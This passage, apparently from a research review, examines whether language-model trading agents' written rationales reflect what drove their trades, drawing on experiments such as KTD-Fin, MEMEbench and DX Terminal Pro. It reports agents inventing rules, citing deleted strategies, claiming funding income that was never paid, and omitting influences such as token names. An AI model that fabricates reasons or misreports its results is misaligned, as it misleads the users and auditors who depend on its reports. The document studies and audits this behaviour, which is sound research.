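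In one of the lists, 26 of the 32 patients took the medicine, and 13 of them recovered. Of the six who didn't take it, three recovered. The recovery rate is 50% in both groups, but a reader who only counts successes sees 13 recoveries with the medicine and three without. This resembles the investment task, where the larger company had twice as many good reports as the smaller one, but the same proportion of good reports.

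Zero is a slightly harsh standard because, with so few patients, the medicine might have a real effect that the list fails to show, and the scale can't record a harmful one. By a rough calculation, this uncertainty would justify a rating of about 9 for the list of 32, still far below the models' ratings. Prior knowledge doesn't explain the ratings either. Some lists were about real drugs such as paracetamol, but the models rated made-up and unnamed treatments at least as highly.

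Carro and colleagues note that models may avoid the ends of a scale and that the study had no human comparison group. They also told the models to reply with only a number. Models might have done much better if they could have worked out the two recovery rates in writing, and trading agents usually can reason in writing.

### Forecasting random numbers

Price series are different again because the order of the values matters. Several experiments use a simple artificial series,

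*x*ₜ = *ρ* *x*ₜ₋₁ + *ε*ₜ

where *ε* is random noise. When *ρ* is 0, each value is independent of the last, and the best forecast is always zero. When *ρ* is 1, the series is a random walk, and the best forecast is the latest value.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, gave the model Qwen3-32B the last 40 values as numbers and asked for the next two changes. They then checked whether the model revised its forecasts too much when it saw a new value. If revisions are the right size, the outcome should on average equal the new forecast. When the values were independent of each other, the outcome fell short of the new forecast by 4.6 points for every 10 points of upward revision. The shortfall would be 5 points for a forecaster who expected each random value to persist, so the model was treating passing noise as almost permanent.

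Of these series, the random walk is the most like a price. The best forecast for a random walk is its latest value, and a forecaster who always gave that value would have no shortfall. Qwen's shortfall was 2.6 points for every 10. Some of this may come from erratic forecasts rather than from seeing trends, because random changes in a forecast also produce a shortfall. Either way, the model forecast movements that nobody could have predicted.

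Gao and colleagues then used real monthly returns of S&P 500 companies from 2016 to 2024, with names and dates removed. When a stock's latest return was 10 percentage points higher, the model's forecast for the following month was about 3.9 points higher, but the actual return was about half a point lower. An earlier study, *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (2024), had found that ChatGPT relied on the most recent returns even more than human forecasters did.

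Other results are more favourable to the models. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, showed charts of the same kind of artificial series to six models. The larger ones, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, made nearly rational forecasts one step ahead. Smaller models from the same companies expected values to persist too long, as people do. The larger models made the same error when they had to forecast five steps ahead. Telling the larger models more about how the series worked made their forecasts worse.

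Larger size may therefore help with forecasts, and Qwen3-32B is a fairly small model. But GPT-5.2, which is larger and newer, still drew connections between ambiguous events, so it would be risky to assume that newer models avoid the problem entirely.

A model that expects too much persistence in one kind of random series can apparently produce too little in another, such as coin flips. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024) found that GPT-4 switched between heads and tails too often when it made up a sequence, as people do, but to a greater degree. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) found the same pattern in GPT-4 and an older model, but not in the version of ChatGPT it tested.

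None of these experiments asked a trading agent to explain a random price. The closest is *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (Wang, 2026), a benchmark for models that read price charts as images. It includes an artificial market in which past prices hold no information about the next movement. Wang proves that when chart patterns and trends are correlated strongly enough, as they tend to be in real markets, no score based on real charts can show whether a model is reading the pattern or extending the trend. The benchmark therefore also uses pairs of charts that differ only in an inserted pattern with a known meaning. The models either ignored the pattern or shifted their answers in the wrong direction, so a fluent technical analysis may have little to do with the pattern it mentions.

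*Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) tested the performance of trading agents in 120 artificial markets that differed in trends, jumps and volatility. But no published experiment seems to have given a text-based trading agent random or shuffled prices and recorded both the causes it names and the orders it places.

At least three-quarters of Qwen's monthly stock forecasts were for a rise or fall of 2% or more, and a round trip on Hyperliquid costs 0.09%. An agent that traded whenever it predicted a move larger than its trading costs would trade most of the time, on forecasts that were slightly worse than no forecast. But Qwen placed no orders in this experiment, and an actual agent might trade less often.

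### Where invented causes may come from

The most familiar explanation is the training text. Market commentary gives a reason for nearly every price movement and often assumes that recent performance will continue. Gao and colleagues think that models learn this habit from the text, and that the people who rate answers during later training may reinforce it. The coin-flip results fit this explanation, since people tend to expect coins to alternate and stocks to follow trends, and models make both mistakes.

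This is still conjecture. Gao and colleagues showed that further training can remove most of the error. After Qwen was trained on about 30,000 examples with correct forecasts, its shortfall on artificial series was no longer statistically significant, while a warning in the prompt had only reduced it. So the error isn't built into the model's design, but its origin is still unknown, because training can correct a habit whatever its source. A direct test would be to train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes market commentary, and compare their explanations.

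Training may also reward a model for giving an answer when "no identifiable cause" would be more accurate. Chacón Sartori uses the philosopher Peter Lipton's distinction between "lovely" explanations, which are elegant and satisfying, and "likely" ones, which are probably true. He suggests that models learn to produce lovely explanations because people find them compelling. This is plausible, but none of the experiments above compared a model before and after training on human ratings.

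One comparison weakly suggests that later training matters. Llama 8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B are closely related and differ mainly in their later training. Llama rated the ambiguous events at 5.94 and DeepSeek at 4.14. Two models are very little evidence, though, and DeepSeek was the more biased of the two on the investment task.

The format of the question can force an answer, as happened in the experiments themselves. Bini and colleagues found that models sometimes refused to forecast from a chart, so they added an instruction to always give a concrete number. Mai and colleagues discarded answers that didn't commit to a choice. Nof1's harness required a justification for every order, which similarly left few ways to indicate that an order had no reason behind it. Nobody in these studies measured how many fewer causes models would invent if "none" were an allowed answer.

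However, a justification field can't be the only reason models find causes where none exist. Carro and colleagues forbade explanations, and their models still rated useless medicines as effective. The field may prompt a model to state a mistaken judgment that it would have made anyway.

Missing information also seems to play a part. In Chacón Sartori's compiler experiments, where the models had little information, the share of successful actions was 31 percentage points higher than the share of correct explanations. In a second set of experiments, on adjusting the settings used to train other models, the models could see the relevant quantities, and correct explanations were 30 points more common than successful actions. The models apparently gave better explanations when they had relevant information, but the two tasks differ in many other ways. A trading agent that keeps notes may also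 later treat an explanation it invented as information.

The best-supported mechanism is that vivid details distract a model from how often such things happen anyway. Suppose headlines about a cryptocurrency arrive at random, ten minutes apart on average. About 39% of its price movements will then follow a headline within five minutes by chance. A model that notices the headlines but ignores this base rate will mistake them for causes.

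Mai and colleagues found signs of this in three open models' explanations of the ambiguous events. Between 24% and 33% of the reasoning the researchers labelled relied on the events being close together in time. Inside the models, the reminder to weigh alternatives reduced activity in features linked to details of the story and increased activity in features linked to analysis. A reminder of similar length about formatting had no comparable effect. Making these changes directly inside the models also lowered the ratings, which is evidence that the changes influence the answer.

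If these features controlled how readily a model sees connections, reversing the change should have raised the ratings. But Llama's average stayed almost the same, at 5.98 compared with 5.94, and many of its answers became unusable. The experiment shows that boosting analytical features can suppress an unsupported connection in small models, but not that a shortage of them caused the connection.

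## Do an agent's stated reasons come from the data, and do they drive the trade?

A trading agent's stated reason may come from somewhere other than the data in the prompt. Whether or not it does, it may have had no effect on the order. Researchers can investigate where a reason comes from by hiding part of the input and comparing what the agent writes. To find out whether the reason affected the order, they have to change something and see whether the order changes too.

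### The same prices without the names

Zhu and colleagues built a benchmark, KTD-Fin, in which agents manage a simulated portfolio of stocks from the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies. The agents make decisions once a day and see only prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them, so anything they write about a company's business comes from their training. That training can also distort the returns. Li, Wang and Ma (2026) point out in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* that the training data of a model trained in 2024 already show which way stocks moved in 2018–2020.

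The harness can hide the stock names, the dates, both or neither. It replaces a hidden name with an alias such as "asset_0006" and a hidden date with a count of days. When the agent calls a tool, the harness looks up the real stock, then puts the alias back before returning the data. Hiding names or dates doesn't change the returns or volatilities.

With everything visible, the main test model, Step-3.5-Flash, described the stock SH601857 (PetroChina) as a "defensive blue-chip with strong downside protection, increase position". Past prices can show that a stock has fallen little, but not that the company is a blue chip. The model also called Kweichow Moutai a "liquor leader" and classed Yangtze Power as a defensive utility. These descriptions are accurate enough, unlike Claude's missing Bitcoin breakout. But the prompt had told the model to use only the information it was given, and what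 it learned about a company in training may be years old.

When the harness hid both names and dates, the same model cited figures such as "20-day return +27.4%, low volatility 0.0255". With only the dates hidden, it still used the company lore. With only the names hidden, it justified one purchase by saying that the "current valuation is reasonable" and another by citing strong "fundamental support". It had no earnings or other accounts to value a company with, and it didn't know which company it was buying. These statements can't be memories of the company, so cutting off memory doesn't by itself stop a model from inventing reasons.

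The model can also cite a correct number in a bad argument. It called a volatility of 2.34% low when it bought Moutai, but called 8.31% "relatively contained" when it bought a chipmaker whose shares had doubled in twenty days.

Zhu and colleagues print only fourteen of these rationales, three or four for each version. The examples show that a visible name can bring a company's reputation into a rationale, but Zhu and colleagues don't count how often this or any other kind of reason occurred. The disguise seems to work fairly well. When ten models tried to identify the hidden stocks, the best model included the right one among its five guesses 10.2% of the time, compared with about 1.7% for five random guesses from 300 stocks.

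The effect on trading differed between models. The researchers ran three others with everything visible and with both names and dates hidden, in ten periods of about 43 trading days each:

| | Names and dates | Median return | Days without an order | Yearly turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | visible | −0.15% | 18% | 26.7 |
| | hidden | −1.43% | 12% | 29.9 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 | visible | −2.97% | 3% | 31.3 |
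| | hidden | −4.07% | 0% | 33.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | visible | −0.40% | 20% | 21.4 |
| | hidden | −1.44% | 2% | 73.5 |

A turnover of 21.4 means that a year's purchases and sales add up to 21.4 times the value of the portfolio. Claude's turnover more than tripled when the names and dates disappeared. KTD-Fin charges 5 basis points for a purchase and 15 for a sale, or 10 on average, so over one test period the extra trading cost roughly

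(73.5 − 21.4) × 0.1% × 43/252 ≈ 0.9%

of the portfolio. Claude's median return fell by about one percentage point, so trading costs may account for most of the drop. (Medians over ten periods don't subtract exactly.) The same calculation explains almost none of the fall for the other two models.

Claude traded more when company names were hidden, and the other two models traded slightly more, whereas hiding the names should have reduced trading if stories about companies drove it. The published rationales come from Step-3.5-Flash, so nobody can compare Claude's extra trades with the reasons it wrote.

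In another version of the benchmark, Step-3.5-Flash received no price data, only a list of stocks and the state of its account. It traded when the list used real names, with a median loss of 0.16%, but kept everything in cash when the list used aliases, which it could do because the prompt allowed an empty list of orders. Familiar names were therefore enough to make the model trade without price data. Zhu and colleagues write in their introduction that the model declined to trade in 25 of 25 cases when it saw the same numbers without names. Their examples include purchases under those conditions, so this figure probably belongs to the version without prices.

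Even reasons that come from the data may not be good. In a longer test from January 2024 to April 2026, with names and dates hidden, five of ten models earned more than the index. The researchers then removed the part of each portfolio's return that came from the general market and from broad styles, such as buying stocks that had recently risen. The remainder, which measures the choice of individual stocks, was +0.2% for Claude Opus 4.7 and negative for the other nine models.

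The holdings from that test also allow a rough comparison with the stated reasons. On average, the ten models' portfolios leaned strongly towards stocks with intraday momentum, which fits the frequent mentions of recent gains in the rationales. They also leaned slightly towards more volatile stocks, although low volatility is a stated reason for both published purchases made with names and dates hidden. This is only a hint that "low volatility" was a phrase the model tended to add, because the holdings are averages over ten models and the rationales come from one.

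### News for a price that has already moved

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Building Social World Models with Large Language Models*, gave models real news and asked which items had moved prices on Polymarket and Kalshi, two prediction markets. A contract on these markets pays out if a stated event happens, so its price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. For each daily price change, they gave the model the change, the contract's earlier prices and up to 30 news items from the preceding days. The model then divided responsibility for the change among the items, and could also assign it to none of them.

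One contract was on whether the Bank of Japan would raise interest rates by 21 to 40 basis points in December 2025. Its price jumped from 0.690 to 0.844, and the model gave a score of 0.95 to an article reporting that the bank would consider the "pros and cons" of an increase. The article appeared before the jump, and news that a central bank is weighing an increase should raise the probability of one. That is reasonable support, although the headline only weakly suggests an increase and nobody checked how prices had reacted to similar articles.

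Another contract was a bet on whether Ethereum would reach $6,000 by the end of 2026. Its price fell from 0.320 to 0.225 and later recovered. The model gave a score of 0.75 to an article reporting that Ethereum was trading flat. It also named this article as the cause of price changes in several other Ethereum contracts, whether their prices had risen or fallen. Yu and colleagues conclude that the score reflected only a shared topic. The article came before the price change, so checking time stamps alone would not have ruled it out as a cause.

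Models differ greatly in how often they name a cause. On the same data, the larger Qwen3.5-397B named a news item for 11.9% of the price changes and the smaller Qwen3-32B for 47.8%. Both could answer "none", so offering that option doesn't guarantee that a model will use it often. Nobody knows the correct share, but it should be higher than on ordinary days because the researchers picked days with large price changes and matching news.

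Some evidence suggests that the attributions follow real news. The models assigned a cause to 19% of changes on Kalshi and 10% on Polymarket, and large moves reversed less often on Kalshi (17%) than on Polymarket (42%). As with stocks, price movements may last longer when there is news behind them. But these are only two platforms, and Yu and colleagues suspect that the difference between them comes from more automated trading on Polymarket.

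### Plans that predict orders

The model that blamed the flat-Ethereum article had no money to trade with. If it had, its explanation, though baseless, could still have made it sell. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) has the most evidence on the link between what agents write and what they order. In its simulated markets, 20 or 24 agents traded one stock over 20 rounds. The agents ran on fourteen models, mostly older ones such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

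In each round, an agent wrote an analysis, price forecasts and orders. It also updated two notes to read in the next round, one with its plans and one with lessons it had learned. Ouyang and Sui scored each note as 1 if it had more words about buying than about selling, −1 if it had fewer, and 0 if the numbers were equal.

When an agent's plan scored one point higher, the agent was 20 percentage points more likely to be a net buyer in the next round. The difference between a selling plan and a buying plan, which are two points apart, is about 41 percentage points. For the lessons it is about 33. These estimates compare each agent with itself and adjust for differences between rounds and simulations. The notes also predicted the agents' price forecasts, although the link between plans and next-round forecasts was no longer statistically significant after those adjustments.

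Ouyang and Sui call the text a "causal driver" of trading. There is decent reason to suspect this, because the agent reads its earlier plan before it places the next order, and a language model's output depends on everything in its context. They make the same argument about forecasts. Expected returns predicted the agents' purchases much more strongly than they predict those of human retail investors, and a model that has just written a high forecast has that number in its context when it writes the order.

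The regressions can't confirm it, however, because the note and the order may both follow from something else. Suppose the model reads the price history and leans towards buying or selling, each half the time. Its note matches this leaning with probability *a* and its order with probability *b*, and the note has no influence on the order. Buying will still be more common after a buying note than after a selling note, by

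(2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1)

With *a* and *b* both at 82%, the difference is 0.64 × 0.64 ≈ 0.41, the same as in the simulated markets. In this imaginary case, deleting every note would not change any orders. Real agents probably fall somewhere in between, and we can't tell where from a correlation.

The forecasts may even have shaped the notes, rather than the other way around. Ouyang and Sui describe agents that write their notes before deciding anything, but the output format in their appendix puts the forecasts and orders first and the notes last. A model writes from beginning to end, so if the agents followed that format, a note could affect the next round's order but not the forecast in the same reply.

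When the researchers varied the agents' instructions, prompts that encouraged trend-following enlarged price bubbles. This shows that instructions affect trading, but not whether the agents' own notes do. To test the notes, researchers could keep the prices, portfolio and instructions fixed, replace a saved buying plan with a selling plan, and count how many orders change.

### Influences that the rationale leaves out

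In MEMEbench, models favoured tokens with animal names while citing market data. Barton and colleagues, who created the test, varied only the token's name. They reconstructed trading situations from their live market and rotated 383 names through them in 18,560 model calls, so the same price history appeared under different names. The pattern was similar for Claude, GPT, Grok and Qwen.

Because the market data stayed the same, the name must have caused the difference, as position did in the stocking experiment. This is much stronger evidence about causes than a correlation between notes and orders, but it shows only that the name had an effect. The market data may also have influenced the choice, in which case the explanations were incomplete, not simply false. Barton and colleagues don't say how much more often the models chose animals. If the name changes only one purchase in fifty, omitting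 it doesn't make most rationales worse, but if it changes one in three, an auditor who reads only the rationales will badly misunderstand the agent.

An irrelevant influence can also change an agent's decisions without changing its beliefs. In *Memory and Generative AI*, Zheng (2025) found that a model made riskier choices after seeing images with positive emotional content, although it could still update its beliefs in a mathematically correct way. In slides on the same work, *Memory & Generative AI*, Zheng reports that even irrelevant memories changed investment decisions but not beliefs. This is hard to reconcile with the simulated markets, where purchases were closely linked to forecasts. An agent that used its forecast to justify a trade influenced by an irrelevant memory would report the forecast correctly but leave out what had changed its decision.

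Trading systems that work in stages produce more text, but the text from early stages can be misleading. *TRUSTTRADE* (Li, Gonsalves and colleagues, 2026) compared nine language-model traders with 19 students and faculty members at Harvard. The people mostly ended with the action they had favoured at earlier stages. The models' intermediate decisions often differed sharply from the final order, and agreement came abruptly at the last step. Li and colleagues see this as a sign that the models react to the latest input instead of building up a judgement.

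That may be so, but a change of mind isn't evidence of an unfaithful rationale, because new information at a later stage can justify the change. Still, a reader of an early analysis that favours buying can't assume that it explains the order that followed, or even agrees with it.

### When does a rationale count as an explanation?

Outside trading, researchers have tested whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by editing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. Wang (2026) reviews this work in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* and reports that writing out intermediate steps can improve a model's answers, but the model may not use those steps to reach them. Recent reasoning models often fail to mention factors that influenced them, and sometimes settle on an answer before they have written much of the reasoning. Omissions like the unmentioned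 animal names therefore also occur outside crypto trading. These experiments don't establish a general rate of faithfulness, and even if they did, it might not hold for a different model, prompt and task.

Wang writes about using language models to explain people's decisions, but the argument applies by analogy to trading agents. Wang distinguishes three abilities that researchers tend to conflate: predicting a decision, giving a plausible rationale for it, and identifying what actually shaped it. Accurate predictions are evidence of the first, and convincing rationales are evidence of the second. Even together they don't establish the third, because a system that predicts choices and then invents convincing reasons for them would do equally well.

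An agent's rationale may be plausible, agree with its order and cite mostly correct numbers, but these properties can't show that the rationale produced the trade. If one program picked the stocks and another, which saw only the data and the finished order, wrote the reasons, the text would have all three properties without having influenced the trade.

An agent's stated reason is more likely to explain a trade than an outsider's guess, because the same model writes the reason and places the order. How much more likely depends on when the model writes the reason. In KTD-Fin's order format, the direction, size and confidence score come before the reason. If the model fills in the fields in that order, the text in the reason field can't have caused the purchase, because the model had already written "BUY". Earlier reasoning by the model might have caused both the order and the stated reason.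 A developer could put the reason field first, which would allow the reason to influence the order but wouldn't guarantee that it does.

Another objection is that the standard is too strict, since people's accounts of their own choices would often fail it too. Wang's answer, in effect, is to claim less. Anyone who accepts a rationale as an explanation should name the cause it supposedly identified, then look for evidence that could not have come from inventing a plausible story. For example, one can test the claim "The agent bought because the 20-day return was high" by lowering that return in the prompt, leaving everything else alone, and seeing whether the agent still buys. This is far easier with a trading agent than with a human investor, who can't forget the first decision and make it again.

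### What an auditor can do with a logged rationale

An auditor can start by checking a rationale's factual claims, whether or not the rationale reflects why the agent traded. The auditor can do this only if the log includes what the agent saw. In DX Terminal Pro, each record linked the user's settings and instructions to the full prompt, the model's reasoning, the order, the result of the software checks, the portfolio and the final transaction. In KTD-Fin, a program with such a record could flag every mention of a company's valuation, because the agents never receive the data needed to value a company.

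A rationale can also help predict what the agent will do next, whether or not it causes the action. If buying plans tend to come before purchases, a risk manager can use them as a warning. The manager would need to check the plans against actual orders regularly, because a new model or prompt could weaken the link without changing how the plans look.

Collected rationales are useful for finding faults in the harness. While preparing DX Terminal Pro, Barton and colleagues had a model label 4,900 reasoning samples by what seemed to have driven each decision, and compared the labels with measures such as the trade rate. When the sentence about the 2.3% trading fee was in the eighth paragraph of the prompt, 3% of the reasoning samples mentioned fees. After the developers moved the same sentence to the first paragraph, 74% did, with the fee, the model and the market unchanged. An auditor who read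 only the second set of logs might have concluded that these agents were unusually careful about costs, when the logs mainly reflected the layout of the prompt.

A suspicious rationale deserves more weight than an innocent one. If an agent writes that it bought a stock for the stock's reputation, against its instructions, the auditor can test whether reputation affects its orders. If the agent cites only market data, something else may still have influenced the trade. For example, a search of the MEMEbench explanations for a fondness for animals would probably have found very little.

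To establish why an agent made a trade, an auditor has to rerun the agent with the suspected cause removed. The log therefore needs to contain the exact prompt, model version and settings as well as the rationale. One rerun is not enough, because most agents include some randomness and may give a different order even when nothing has changed. If an agent buys in 60% of runs with a token's real name and 50% with a neutral one, it takes roughly 390 runs of each version to detect the difference reliably. Those runs measure how the name affects the frequency of buying, but they can't establish whether it decided the one purchase that prompted the audit.

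## What happens after an agent has written an invented rule or fact down?

An agent often sees its logged rationale again within minutes, possibly weeks before an auditor reads it. In DX Terminal Pro, agents gave a one- or two-line reason with every call to buy, sell or observe. Later prompts listed an agent's recent calls under the heading "Previous decisions", so an invented reason could reappear as part of the agent's own history.

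Here is a made-up case, based on a motive that Barton and colleagues eventually banned by name, the "buffer rebuild":

1. An agent with little cash sells some of a token and writes "restoring cash buffer". Its user never asked for a buffer.
2. Five minutes later, the sale and the note appear in the next prompt, near the prices and the user's real instructions.
3. The model takes the earlier sale as a precedent, sells again and writes "maintaining buffer rule".
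4. The history now contains two decisions that agree with each other. If the agent spends the cash on tokens, the "rule" gives it a reason to sell once more.

Each swap costs 2.3%, and the agent receives no new information about the market at any point. The second note seems to support the first but only repeats it.

An agent with a lasting memory may write a fact once and read it back many times, as *ConsistencyGate* (2026) points out, so one error becomes a false premise for many later decisions. The longest-running agents in DX Terminal Pro went through more than 6,000 cycles. In a chat, a wrong answer usually reaches a person, who can ignore it. It can still mislead the model later in the same conversation, but it often disappears when the conversation ends.

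A false rule is also hard to detect from market results. Barton and colleagues compare this with coding, where a program fails a test if the agent makes up the name of a function, whereas a made-up trading rule produces no error message. If each trade prompted by a worthless rule has an even chance of a gain before fees, the chance of at least six gains in ten trades is 386/1,024, or 38%, so more than a third of worthless rules would seem to be working.

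### Rules that nobody wrote

In tests before DX Terminal Pro's launch, 57% of sell decisions cited invented rules such as "Hierarchy rule #2" and "Rule A". The share fell to 3% after the developers removed law-like wording from the prompt, forbade invented thresholds and named rules, and described past decisions as "context, not binding precedent".

The rule names may have come from the prompt. The final prompt contains a numbered "decision hierarchy", which puts the user's high-priority instructions second. If earlier drafts had a similar list, an agent that cited "Hierarchy rule #2" may have turned a ranking of instructions into a rule about selling.

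The final prompt also bans a list of invented motives, including "zero-balance requirement", "mandatory redeployment" and "idle ETH urgency" (ETH, or Ether, was the currency the agents traded with). Most of these would push an agent to trade, either to spend spare cash or to sell tokens to raise some. The prompt accepts only a stop-loss, a profit target, a user's strategy or a broken thesis as a reason to sell. But an agent can always make up a reason why its thesis has failed.

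Barton and colleagues measured such failures using their 4,900 labelled reasoning samples. The model Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned the labels, and the researchers don't describe a comparison with human readers. A citation of "Rule A" is easy to verify by checking whether the prompt contains such a rule. Vaguer motives require more judgement, and some of the recorded failures will be the classifier's mistakes.

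A fall from 57% to 3% is too large to be explained by a few wrong labels. But the developers changed the wording in several ways and don't report how much each change contributed. Only the sentence about precedent directly targeted the loop. If the ban on named rules caused most of the fall, the result is weak evidence about memory, and some agents may have stopped naming rules that they still followed.

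Barton and colleagues also don't report how many sales the new wording prevented. The test therefore shows that a prompt can make agents write far fewer invented rules, but not that this led to fewer trades.

### When a clock or a percentage becomes a rule

DX Terminal Pro invoked each agent about every five minutes, an interval the developers called a tick. The interval was a technical choice and carried no information about prices. Some agents still used elapsed time as a reason to trade, writing for example that the "last trade was 6 ticks ago". Barton and colleagues call this cadence trading.

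The agents' memory probably helped to sustain cadence trading. A list of past actions at regular intervals looks like a schedule, and each action that follows it makes the pattern clearer. The developers banned fixed rhythms and filtered repeated observations out of the agents' memory. They report that cadence trading became less common, but give no figures.

An agent can have good reason to count ticks. The final prompt required agents to wait eight ticks, about 40 minutes, before buying back a token they had just sold. But an agent is mistaken if it treats the end of a waiting period as a reason to trade, because it only means that the trade is allowed.

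At DX Terminal Pro's fees, even small trades on a schedule are expensive. An agent that swapped 2% of its portfolio every six ticks would make about 48 swaps a day and pay

48 × 2% × 2.3% ≈ 2.2%

of the portfolio in daily fees. Over the 21 days of the event, that would consume more than a third of its money.

Agents can also apply real instructions more rigidly than intended. Users set how active their agent should be on a scale from 1 to 5. In one version of the prompt, the developers gave each level a minimum percentage of calls on which the agent should only observe. They meant these numbers as loose guidance on pace, but the model treated them as targets. Agents at level 5, the most active setting, traded on 8.3% of calls, less often than agents at level 3 (10.7%) or level 4 (12.9%).

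The developers replaced the percentages with comparative wording, and the levels returned to their intended order. During the live event, the share of calls that resulted in a trade ranged from 2.8% at the lowest setting to 16.8% at the highest.

The phrase "allocate up to 33%" caused a similar problem. It set a maximum, but some agents read it as an instruction to hold equal shares and tried to restore those shares at every tick. If an agent holds three tokens in equal shares and one rises by 20%, that token then makes up 37.5% of the portfolio. To restore equal thirds, the agent has to sell about 4.2% of the portfolio and put the money into the other two tokens, which costs roughly 0.19% of the portfolio in fees. Barton and colleagues report that tokens in this market typically moved by 10–50% a day, so such an agent would be rebalancing constantly.

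These cases connect a misreading to behaviour more directly than the invented sell rules do, because the trade rate changed when the prompt did. The inverted scale made the most active agents trade too little for their settings, so a hardened rule can also reduce trading.

### Invention in live trading

After the agents began trading real money, the developers left the prompt unchanged for 21 days. In a September 2026 paper, Barton and colleagues report that agents fabricated something in 13.3% of trades at first and in 6.1% three weeks later. When agents decided to observe rather than trade, the rate stayed between 41% and 54%.

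The rates may have fallen because users rewrote their instructions, or because the agents that invented the most stopped trading. The game also eliminated tokens as it went on, which left fewer to write about. The prompt stayed the same, so it can't explain the fall. The 3% from the earlier tests counted only invented rules, and only in sales, so the higher live rates don't show that the repair became less effective.

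The paper doesn't explain how fabrication was identified in the live data. If a model was used again, the low rates are sensitive to its errors. A classifier that wrongly flagged 5% of honest rationales would produce a rate of about 5% even if no agent had invented anything. Such an error could account for most of the 6.1%, but only a small part of the rate among observations.

That higher rate complicates the idea that invented reasons drive excess trading. DX Terminal Pro made about 7.5 million calls and roughly 300,000 transactions, so about 40 in every 1,000 calls led to a trade. At the reported rates, two to five of those 40 trades involved fabrication, as did about 390 to 520 of the other 960 calls, in which the agent only observed. Around 99% of the fabrication therefore accompanied a decision not to trade.

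Part of the reason may be that agents had to write a note even when they had nothing to report. The prompt also told them to observe whenever they couldn't use its exact text to justify a trade. When an agent invents a reason to wait, it pays no fees and may save money. But the invented reason can still do harm if it keeps the agent in a falling token, or if it reappears in a later prompt and blocks a trade the user asked for.

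Barton and colleagues work at DX Research Group, which built and ran the systems they studied. Their main conclusion, that reliability depends largely on the software around the model, also reflects well on the laboratory, which makes such software. Outsiders can check DX Terminal Pro's trades on a public blockchain, but they can't use that record to check the labels. However, the September paper also reports findings unfavorable to the laboratory, namely that its second group of agents lost money and that the researchers retracted three of their own earlier results.

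### Notes that outlast the facts

That second group ran on a system called DXAP, mostly with simulated money at live Hyperliquid prices. Its agents kept memory files that they could add to and rewrite. One agent took 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy whose text someone had already deleted, and it was still citing the strategy three weeks later. This error is harder to spot than "Rule A" because the rule had once been real, so an auditor has to know when the instruction ended as well as whether anyone ever gave it.

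Some agents also reported income from the funding payments on perpetual futures. Traders on the real exchange, Hyperliquid, can earn money this way, but DXAP's simulation paid no funding, so the agents' reports were plausible but false. Barton and colleagues now ignore the profits that agents report and recalculate them from the trades.

Across the group, agents that wrote to memory more often tended to have worse results. The correlation was −0.200, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in results between agents. It is unlikely to be pure chance (*p* = 0.002), but the cause is unclear. False notes may lead to bad trades, or losses may give an agent more to write about. Very active agents might also write more and pay more in fees, without the notes causing the losses or the losses causing the notes.

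About two-thirds of the 77,269 operations on these memory files were compactions, in which an agent rewrites its notes to make them shorter. The file grew in 40% of the compactions. The extra text may have been accurate, but adding material while condensing notes gives a model another opportunity to invent rules or facts.

Deleting a bad note may not solve the problem either. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe how an error can return after its source is deleted. A stored rule affects the agent's actions, which the agent records. When it later looks through the record for lessons, it may infer the same rule again. In the made-up case above, deleting the "buffer rule" could leave behind a history of sales whenever cash was low. A model that searched this history for a strategy might well conclude that it should keep a buffer.

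Wang, Panaganti and Zhou tested different kinds of agent memory on household tasks, online shopping and simple science experiments, with three open models. Averaged over the nine combinations of task type and model, agents that stored only records of earlier attempts succeeded at 53.5% of new tasks. Agents that also stored the rules they had inferred succeeded at 49%. Agents that inferred guidance from the records when a task called for it, then discarded that guidance, succeeded at 60%.

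Saved rules weren't always harmful. Gemma, one of the three models, did better with them on two of the three kinds of task. The third design also learned from experience which type of guidance to use, so its advantage doesn't come only from discarding rules. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou found associations between old and new rules, which are consistent with errors returning after deletion but don't prove that they do. Their tasks end in a clear success or failure. False rules might last longer in trading, where the outcome of any one trade is mostly luck, but the study didn't include trading.

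Barton and colleagues reached a similar view of memory through their work on DX Terminal Pro. Retrieving old text that resembled the current situation often increased the risk of hallucination, because prices, settings and strategies had since changed. They used recent, structured records labelled with their source instead.

### Accurate summaries that change the recommendation

A memory can mislead an agent even if nobody invented anything, because shortening a text tends to remove the doubts in it. In an example from *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), someone mentions that Alice has been promoted, and a memory program stores this as "Alice's clearance is admin". An agent that controls access then grants her requests, with nothing in the stored memory to show that the claim began as hearsay. A trading agent's "possible breakout" could become "breakout" in the same way.

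*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a summary can change an investment judgement. GPT-5.4 mini reduced 300 management discussions from quarterly reports and 297 earnings calls, all from large US companies, to twenty bullet points each, about 4–5% of the original length. Two other models read either the full text or the summary and judged whether it pointed to the share price falling by more than 5% over the next quarter, rising by more than 5%, or landing somewhere in between.

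| What the models read | Judgement changed: quarterly reports | Judgement changed: earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| The full text again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| An ordinary summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| A summary written to keep caveats and comparisons | 21.2% | 22.1% |

Each judgement in the table averages three readings, which removes some of the randomness. Two single readings of the same full text disagreed about 10% of the time, so an agent that reads a document only once should expect roughly that much change even without a summary. Summaries still add far more change than rereading does.

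The main loss seems to be context. In the quarterly reports, facts that qualified or explained a headline result made up 25% of the original but only 9% of the summary. When Lee and colleagues put the missing context back, 37% of the changed judgements returned to the original answer. Adding the same number of other facts restored only 16–19%, so the extra length alone doesn't explain the recovery.

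In one earnings call, managers at the defence company Lockheed Martin said a possible role in Golden Dome, a planned missile-defence system, was too uncertain to put a figure on. They also warned that older programmes might still cause losses. One summary called Golden Dome and munitions "the main new upside" and left out the warning. A model had judged the full call to be neutral, but it predicted a rise after reading this summary.

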